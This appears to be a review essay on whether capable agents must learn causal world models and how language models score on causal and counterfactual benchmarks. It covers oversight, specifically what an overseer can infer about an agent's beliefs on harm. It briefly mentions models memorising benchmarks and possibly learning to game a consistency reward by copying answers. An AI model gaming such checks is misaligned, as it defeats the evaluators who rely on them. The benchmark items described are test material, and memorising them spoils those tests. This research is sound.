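A designer who penalises side effects or blameworthy choices relies on the agent to predict what its actions will do. If every capable agent has to learn this anyway, the designer doesn't have to supply the knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a theorem Conant and Ashby published in 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system it controls in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state. People often cite the theorem as proof of a much stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

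### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts. Distribution shifts are changes in the environment, and regret is the expected utility of the best available policy minus that of the agent's own policy. If the agent's regret is zero across these shifts, the model is exact.

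A made-up greenhouse example shows how the proof works. An agent decides whether to spray tomato plants that it cannot see. Compared with leaving a plant alone, spraying gains 1 if the plant already has mould and loses 1 if it doesn't. When staff run fans to dry the air, 20 per cent of plants get mould. Spraying then gains 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent should leave the plants alone. If it sprayed them, its regret would be 0.6.

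An observer who knows the agent's utility function can work out the 20 per cent figure from its choices. The observer tells the agent that each plant stood under a fan with probability q, and that staff deliberately gave mould to the rest. The agent sprays if q is 0 and doesn't if q is 1. Spraying scores −0.6q + (1 − q), which is zero when q is 0.625. As q rises, the observer sees the agent stop spraying at 0.625 and works backwards from that value to the mould rate.

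Repeating this with the fans off shows whether the fans affect mould. In the full proof, the observer sets every variable but one, finds out how that one responds, and repeats this for each variable. This gives every causal arrow that matters to the agent's utility, and the probabilities that go with it.

Real agents make mistakes. If the agent's regret could be as high as 0.1, it might stop spraying anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, and the observer could infer only that the mould rate was between 11 and 27 per cent. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the observer's error grows in proportion to it, though the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

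The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least as much knowledge.
- It copes with every "local" change to the environment, meaning one that alters a variable without regard to the others, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- Its decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. Spraying a plant, for example, can't change whether it already had mould.
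- No single policy is best in every environment.

Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. It can exclude, for example, an environment where a variable changes the spread of the agent's utility but never its average, and so does not affect the agent's choices.

Richens and Everitt expected that the third assumption could be dropped. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

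The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will give an agent a causal model. Suppose an agent has only old records, in which damp air and mould go together. Damp air may cause mould, or a leaking pipe may cause both, and the records can't show which. The agent therefore can't tell whether fans will help, and it may do badly once somebody installs them. If it does badly, it isn't a capable agent in the theorem's sense.

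### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as the stages of a repair, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

An observer can recover the agent's knowledge by making it choose between two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, a robot might first have to bet on whether a sticky door will open more than 30 times in 50 pushes, and then push it 50 times. The observer can vary the number 30 to find where the robot changes its bet, which shows roughly how often it expects the door to open.

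Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent that handles goals of 201 steps, even if it succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent. So an agent that pursues long-term goals must have a good model even if it often fails.

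The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, even a perfect agent's choices may leave an error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Such an agent might not know whether a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen at all, which is worrying if the accident is serious.

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. An agent that learns only from its next reward, as in MONA, may therefore never learn the long-term effects of its actions.

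They also tested the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, but the model an observer can recover from a randomising agent is less accurate.

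### Why the guarantee stops at level two

Richens and Everitt recover a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram of causal arrows and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. The network predicts the result of any intervention on those variables. Unlike a structural causal model, it has no equations that fix how the same case would respond to two different actions. Richens and Everitt call the agent's optimal policies "L2-complete", meaning they are enough to answer every level-two question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise describes the recovered model as a causal graph and a joint distribution.

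An agent that only has to pursue many goals needs to know even less. Suppose dampness and mould change in the same time step. The agent must know how its actions affect both, but it can plan well without knowing whether one affects the other. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. They add that a world model supports counterfactual reasoning only with "additional structural assumptions".

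The inert drug and the save-or-kill drug show why competence can't guarantee more. Suppose an agent forecasts survival in hospital wards where staff give the drug to everyone, to no one, or to a random share of patients. With either drug, it has to learn that half the patients survive in every ward. An agent that mistook one drug for the other would make equally good forecasts. In general, if two models agree on every level-two question and the objective is factual, any policy has the same expected score under both, so low regret can't force an agent to learn which model is right.

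The agent may have to learn more if hidden causes also change. Suppose the coin in that example stands for a gene, and the agent must also make forecasts for wards where all patients have the same version of it. With the save-or-kill drug, it has to learn that patients with one version survive only if they take the drug, and patients with the other survive only if they don't. This is level-two knowledge, but it also determines what would have happened to each patient had their treatment been different, because the gene and the drug together determine who survives. The agent can acquire this knowledge only if its training reveals what the gene does.

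Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents will have causal models good enough to support formal definitions of harm, intention and incentives. This is reasonable for the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive, which needs only the causal diagram. It is too optimistic for counterfactual harm, unless the agent's model happens to include the factors that determine who would have recovered without treatment.

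If the agent's goal penalized counterfactual harm, the agent would need level-three knowledge to achieve low regret. But the designer couldn't tell from trials whether its regret was low.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

Recovering a full causal model requires watching an agent under a great many shifts, but an overseer may have seen it in only one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt, works out what the overseer can still infer. They assume the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the overseer watched it.

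In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we call old and new. Forty per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure.

| Share of all patients | Old treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recover | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, don't recover | 20% | 0 |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, recover | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, don't recover | 40% | 40% |

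The hospital now wants the AI to choose between the old and new treatments for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was already healthy, so at least 40 per cent of all patients will recover on the new treatment and at least 20 per cent on the old one. There is no data on how the other 60 per cent will respond, so all or none of them might recover.

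Under the AI's model, the recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent on the new treatment and from 20 to 80 per cent on the old one. The AI might believe the new treatment is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better, so the overseer can't rule out either choice.

The overseer could make a prediction if the new patients were more like the old ones. Suppose the new treatment still cured everyone with healthy blood pressure and the old one cured half of them. If more than two thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, the new treatment would be better whatever happened to the rest, and a grounded AI would choose it. Watching the AI in more environments also narrows the range of choices it might make. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the overseer can't rule out any choice.

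These limits concern level-two questions. The overseer has seen what happens when the AI changes the treatment but not when somebody changes blood pressure, though an experiment could show this.

The assumptions about the agent can be looser, but the ranges are then wider. Suppose the AI has learned its own definition of recovery, which includes at least 90 per cent of the real recoveries among patients with healthy blood pressure. It might then rate the new treatment up to 64 points worse than the old one, instead of 40.

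### Harm and unfairness by the agent's own model

An overseer might also want to know whether an agent believes it is harming people. Bellot and colleagues define the counterfactual harm gap as the harm an action does compared with a default action, according to the agent's own model.

Because a grounded agent's model agrees with the trial data, its estimate of the harm must lie within the same bounds as the true harm. If 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with treatment, those bounds are 0 and 20 per cent. The formula printed in the paper gives 30 to 50 per cent, which must be a mistake, since only 20 per cent of treated patients die.

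Their causal harm gap is limited to people who received the default action and came to no harm. It is the probability, according to the agent's model, that the other action would have harmed them. With the same figures, if treatment was assigned at random, the agent may believe that the treatment would have killed anywhere from none to 40 per cent of the untreated survivors. Bellot and colleagues present this measure as a version of the account that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern defend, but it leaves out the step of holding other facts fixed, so it couldn't handle the case of Batman and the cannonball.

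An agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer from its behaviour. The counterfactual fairness gap is how much a person's outcome would have changed, under the agent's model, if they had belonged to another group. If 70 per cent of people in one group do well under a decision, the agent may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well in the other group. The gap could then be between −70 and +30 points. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

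Bellot and colleagues also consider a level-two measure, direct discrimination, which compares people's expected outcomes when an intervention changes their group and everything else stays fixed. The agent's behaviour can narrow the range of possible values, but the range given by their formula always includes zero. The obstacle is the lack of any experiment that changes people's group, rather than level three. Without one, the agent's model could predict almost any result.

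An overseer could ask the agent what it believes, but Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because what a system says may not match what it will do.

### Having a model without using it to avoid harm

The theorems of Richens and his co-authors apply to very capable agents. No existing system copes with every possible change to its environment, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. The experiment with imperfect agents is encouraging, but its environment had only 20 states, which makes it far simpler than a real setting such as a hospital.

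The theorems also don't show how an agent uses its knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues stress that they prove only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An observer can calculate the mould rate from the greenhouse agent's choices even if the agent follows a long list of memorised rules and never represents mould.

Some networks do seem to use what they have learned. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

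An agent that plans with an accurate model may still have no reason to avoid harm. A robot that walks into a vase may have predicted that the vase would break. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem makes this more worrying, because it shows that a good causal model lets an agent find effective policies for any goal that depends on the modelled variables, including a harmful one.

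## What tests show about language models at each level

The theorems about capable agents don't show what any existing system has learned. Researchers can test what language models have learned by asking them causal questions and marking the answers. Several tests sort their questions by Pearl's three levels, and models often score worst on the ones labelled counterfactual, the third level. Many of those questions can be answered without level-three reasoning, so the low scores don't necessarily show a weakness at that level.

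### CLadder and its shortcuts

The best-known test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Their software picks a causal diagram, some probabilities and one of ten types of question. It calculates the answer from the formal model, then writes the problem in English as a yes-or-no question.

Here are three items in CLadder's style, with invented numbers. In a certain town, 40 per cent of people smoke. Thirty per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have a cough, and nothing affects both smoking and coughing.

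| Level | Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Do most people have a cough? | 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% | No |
| Two | Would making people smoke raise their chance of a cough? | 30% is more than 10% | Yes |
| Three | Would fewer of the smokers have a cough if they had never smoked? | 10% is less than 30% | Yes |

The level-three question is about what would have happened to actual smokers if they hadn't smoked. Since nothing affects both smoking and coughing, they would have coughed as often as the non-smokers do, so this question can be answered with the same numbers as the level-two question.

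In 2023, GPT-4 got 62 per cent of CLadder's questions right, when guessing would get about 50. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report that models that reason before answering regularly scored over 90 per cent by 2026, but they doubt that the models have become better at causal reasoning.

A model can answer many of the level-two items correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", even when the item lists seven probabilities. This shortcut would fail in the invented hospital, where treated patients survive more often although giving everyone the drug would lower survival. A test on which the shortcut nearly always works can't show whether a model can distinguish association from intervention.

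Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it got 87 per cent right. They also trained four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored 52 to 64 per cent before this training, and all four scored above 80 per cent after 2,000 examples and above 94 per cent after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

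Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal diagram and background conditions from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the answer depends on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data.

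The deletions are weaker evidence than they look. A competent person who wasn't shown the diagram would probably assume there was no hidden common cause, and on these questions that assumption would usually be right. We also shouldn't expect scores to drop to 50 per cent when one number is missing, because someone who knows only that 90 per cent of smokers cough can reasonably guess that fewer non-smokers do.

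Other results are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did so after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly 8 per cent of the time.

Leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They had to answer in one word, which may have limited their ability to work through the questions. The random forest scored 79.1 per cent on the same questions, so a high score wouldn't be strong evidence of counterfactual reasoning either.

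### Taking away the familiar names

A model might also do well on CLadder because it already knows that smoking causes cancer. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tested this by replacing the names in CLadder's questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. The numbers and the causal structure stayed the same. These are the average scores of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Level | Familiar names | Placeholders | Points lost |
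|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Two | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Three | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Yu and Zhou argue that if placeholders only made questions harder, scores would have dropped at level one too. But the models were already doing no better than guessing at level one, so their scores could hardly fall. Their margin over guessing fell by about two thirds at level two and by a little under half at level three. The gap between the levels is therefore smaller than it appears from the raw figures of 7.6 and 2.7.

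The breakdown by subject is more convincing. With placeholders, the models scored 21.3 points lower on questions about vaccines and 12.1 points lower on questions about smoking, where they could have known the answer beforehand. They scored 8.8 points higher on questions about water. Placeholders made almost no difference on questions that already used made-up words.

All five models are small, and Yu and Zhou took each answer from the first word the model produced, so the model couldn't reason before answering. Nine larger models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points at level two under the same restriction. Size alone therefore doesn't remove the reliance on names. However, these results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform if it could reason first.

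### When a question needs level three

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, apply a stricter standard. They point out that a question about a past case needs level three only if the answer depends on some hidden fact that we have to infer from what actually happened. An easy way to check is to change the reported outcome and see whether the correct answer changes. If it doesn't, we have nothing to learn from the outcome, and the question is really a level-two question in the past tense. (The check doesn't cover questions about the future, which are on level three if they combine two outcomes of the same person.)

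In one problem, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each for an office lunch and gets 14 per cent off. He also pays an unstated service fee for each tray, and his total is $353.88. What would he have paid for 11 trays?

Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The other $3 on Ravi's bill must be the fee, so it is 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays cost $643.28 after the discount, plus $5.50 in fees, for a total of $648.78. In the level-two version, the problem gives the fee, so we can ignore Ravi's actual bill.

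A quicker way is to divide Ravi's bill by 6 and multiply by 11, because every charge is per tray. This still requires the actual bill, so the problem passes the check. The same calculation would also predict the bill for Ravi's next order if the fee stayed the same. Level-two predictions often require inferring a hidden fact from an outcome too.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 93.1 per cent of these problems when they included the hidden amount and 68.6 per cent when they left it out. Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, scored 95.1 and 82.2 per cent.

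Most of the test uses short computer programs instead of word problems. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden whole number from 1 to 6 and returns the remainder after dividing the result by 6. When the input was 2, the output was 2, and the model has to say what the output could have been if the input had been 3. The hidden number must be 1 or 4, so the output could have been 3 or 0, and the model has to give both to get full marks.

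The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025. Each figure is the percentage of problems for which a model gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |

Vashishtha and colleagues found that scores typically dropped by 25 to 40 per cent from level two to level three for models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers revealed the hidden numbers, o4-mini's score was nearly perfect.

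Some of that drop comes from the extra work. With the number hidden, a model has to work backwards through the program to find it before running the program forwards, and it was not allowed to execute any code. Vashishtha and colleagues count trying every possible hidden number as a failure of strategy, but this is a good method for a computer, even if it is tedious to do in words.

Another model, o4-mini, graded the models' written reasoning on strategy and calculation separately to try to distinguish the two. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately but were no better at planning, which here means inferring the hidden number first and then using it. This suggests the models' trouble in 2025 was partly with the method itself.

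### Questions that only change a premise

Several recent tests with "counterfactual" questions would fail the check. One is *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,145 short texts, each with three multiple-choice questions. One text describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the damage to his heart grew. The questions are about what caused his poor blood flow, what a procedure to open the artery would do, and whether he would have suffered less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

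Li and colleagues published these scores in April 2026, for models that saw no worked examples:

| | Cause given in the text | New action | Changed past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Next (Thinking) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The scores fall steadily, but the columns don't match the three levels. The question of what caused this patient's poor blood flow is about attribution, which would normally be level three, but it is easy here because the text gives the cause, so it mostly tests reading. The questions about a changed past require the model to replace one event in the story and work out what follows. The text already explains how the damage grew, so the model doesn't have to infer anything hidden about the patient.

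The main difference between the last two columns is that only a changed past contradicts the text, and models evidently reason less accurately from a premise that does so. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers on the changed-past questions had no basis in the text, and another quarter contradicted the text or the question. When Li and colleagues added the relevant passages to the question as a separate item in a follow-up experiment, accuracy on the changed-past questions rose by 4.6 points. This suggests that the problem is more with keeping to the evidence than with any particular level of causal reasoning.

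Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divide counterfactual reasoning into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal diagram, finding which variable the question changes, and predicting the outcome. They use 11 existing sets of questions about text, images, mathematics and code. At the first stage, GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 for identifying the cause in everyday what-if questions, but 69.3 in questions about what code would do. It scored lower for identifying the steps between cause and outcome, with 87.4 and 63.2 respectively.

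Splitting up the task is a good way to find where a model goes wrong, but the stages leave out the step that makes a question counterfactual. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78. With tutoring, the formula predicts 9 hours of study and a score of 85. That prediction uses only her family's income and the tutoring. If she had actually scored 40, the prediction would still be 85, even though the lower score would suggest that she was finding the subject hard. So the prediction is a level-two forecast for students with her background.

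One of the 11 sets contains sums in unusual number bases, such as 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that such a sum involves no hidden fact. Changing the base just gives the model a different sum.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, describe a test that doesn't need an answer key. A model answers a question, answers it again with one premise changed, and then once more with the change undone. The first and last answers should agree, which they call double counterfactual consistency. For example, 3 boxes of 4 apples hold 12 apples, 5 boxes would hold 20, and going back to 3 boxes should give 12 again.

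Lin and colleagues tested small open models from the Llama 3, Phi and Qwen3 families. On school maths problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent. On short Python programs, they were generally consistent more often than they were right. Lin and colleagues infer that the models had memorised some of the maths problems, so their accuracy made their reasoning look better than it was.

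Consistency is a weak test by itself. A model that answered 13, 20 and 13 to the apple questions would pass. It could also copy its first answer, since it writes all three in one response, and Lin and colleagues warn that a model may learn to do this if it is rewarded for consistency. The questions also test only the interventional level, because changing the number of boxes and changing it back are both interventions, and the model doesn't have to infer anything from an actual outcome.

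Open-ended questions about history, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, are closer to level three because the answer depends on what the world was actually like. Wang, Du and colleagues collected 220 of these questions for *The Illusion of What If*. In August 2026 they reported that GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. Three Chinese models scored between 52 and 55.

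Nobody knows what would have happened without smartphones, so these scores can't measure whether the answers are true. Half of the score is the share of causal steps that the answer spells out, and the other half is for covering the points on a checklist, such as keeping to the premise and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with human markers' (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between the humans). The test is a reasonable measure of how well a model explains a what-if story.

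### Whether training can teach the difference

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) argues that if models often confuse association with intervention, the cause could be the way companies train them. Chang and Geng gave six models 1,360 causal traps, which are level-two questions where reasoning from association leads to the wrong answer. A trap might explain that people who take vitamins live longer mainly because they are richer, and then ask whether handing out vitamins would lengthen lives.

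| Model | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9% |

Most of the six models that Chang and Geng call frontier models were well behind the frontier by February 2026, when their paper appeared. A model from 2024 had the lowest error rate. Prompt wording also matters a good deal, since Llama 3.3's error rate fell to 3.8 per cent in a second run with different prompts.

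GPT-5.2 corrected about a quarter of its remaining errors when the researchers asked whether it was sure, and over three quarters when they told it that it was wrong and criticised its causal reasoning. In a later experiment, an equally detailed critique with no causal vocabulary worked about as well for GPT-5.2, so the detail may have mattered more than the causal content.

Their more ambitious claim is that ordinary training gives a model no signal that separates association from intervention. Language models first learn to predict text, and companies then often reward them for correct answers. A model can clearly be rewarded for bad reasoning this way, because both kinds of reasoning earn the same reward when they lead to the same answer.

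Training may still provide the signal, because in some of the training material the two kinds of reasoning lead to different answers. For example, a model rewarded for answering the traps correctly would receive less reward if it reasoned from association. Ordinary text also includes reports of randomised trials, and predicting the results section of such a report means predicting the effect of an intervention.

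Chang and Geng support their claim with a theorem and a simulation in which a hidden cause affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. A learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99 per cent confident that X causes Y, while their own system put the probability at 1 per cent. But in the theorem, their system's advantage comes from having experimental data, which are records of what happened when it set X itself. The outcome-only learner has no such records. Chang and Geng also prove that an agent's own actions supply such data if it chooses them independently of whatever else affects X, so an agent that learns by acting can get the missing information from outcomes alone.

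Vashishtha and colleagues found direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can teach a causal strategy. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple branches and rewarded them only for the exact set of correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 13.9 to 67.8 per cent on new programs of the same kind. It also improved on two kinds of program it had not trained on, from 17.9 to 36.3 per cent on programs with three hidden numbers and from 3.3 to 8.1 per cent on programs with loops. It got better at word problems like Ravi's too.

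Training the same model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning worked less well, scoring 59.0 per cent on simple branches and only 2.1 per cent on loops. The rewarded models also scored highest for planning, so they seem to have learned to infer the hidden number first, a strategy nobody had shown them.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also raised scores on METER's changed-past questions, from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 62.1 to 70.8 per cent for Llama 3.3. Some of that gain may come from the models learning what kind of answer scores well on the test.

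A trainer can reward a model for correct counterfactual answers about computer programs because the trainer knows the hidden number. When a patient took a drug and died, nobody knows whether the patient would have lived without it, so the trainer can't tell which answer to reward.

### Agents and the newest models

Written questions also can't show whether a system would seek out the causal evidence it needs. Researchers have begun to test this with agents. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it, and *CausalGame* (2026) tests them in games. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 over *CausalGame*'s fourteen scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4 and the older, smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 58.3, though with wide margins of error. Greater general ability doesn't seem to guarantee a better result on this test.

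The newest model in these results is GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how well the best models of late 2026 reason about causes. The older scores are probably a poor guide, because models improved quickly on CLadder, whatever the reason, and a strong reasoning model can easily do a sum like Ravi's.

### Computing a counterfactual and knowing the right model

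All the tests with a definite answer measure how well a language model can work out a counterfactual when the question supplies the causal facts. A computer can do this exactly. Vashishtha and colleagues made their answer key by running the programs, and a language model that can write and run code could do the same. It would try each possible hidden number, keep those that reproduce the actual output, and run the program again with the new input for each number kept. For the program that returns a remainder, this takes six runs to test the hidden numbers and two more with the new input. A low score on such problems is therefore a weakness that software can largely fix.

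Software can't make up for not knowing the right causal model. If a language model has the equations for the save-or-kill drug and the record of a patient who took it and died, it can work out that the patient would have lived without the drug. If it has only the trial results, it can't tell whether the patient would have lived, and neither could a much better reasoner with the same data.

A model that reasons well could still help here by calculating the range of possible answers, explaining which assumptions would narrow it, and suggesting what else to measure. A model trained on a lot of pharmacology may also be able to explain how a drug kills people, which the trial data leave out. *Caliper* treats relying on prior knowledge about smoking as a flaw, because its aim is to isolate reasoning. But a doctor would want an assistant to use such knowledge, as long as it was correct and the assistant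 could say where it came from.

A yes-or-no test such as CLadder doesn't let a model answer that the data don't settle the question. The programs with several possible hidden numbers come closer to allowing this, because a model must list every output that fits. But the model can still read the program, whereas in medicine it would also be unsure how causes produce the outcome.

This matters most for judgments of harm and blame, where the right answer can depend on the level. None of the tests above includes such a case. METER's heart patient comes closest, because a court might ask whether an earlier diagnosis would have spared him some of the damage. But according to the text, the damage grew while the artery was blocked, so predicting the effect of early treatment gives the same answer as counterfactual reasoning. The experiments on GPT-4's intentions examined why the model itself acted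 and didn't test how it judges harm to others.

The two treatments that Richens and colleagues invented would make a better test. A researcher could first give a model only the survival rates and ask which treatment harms more patients. The correct answer is that the rates don't provide enough information to tell. The researcher could then explain how each treatment works, and the correct answer would become treatment 2. The inert drug and the save-or-kill drug could be used the same way to test judgments of blame.

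A model that answered "treatment 2" in both versions would be right in the second but guessing in the first. Measuring accuracy on the second version alone would not reveal this guessing, which is the mistake an overseer should worry about most in a system that estimates harm from trial data.
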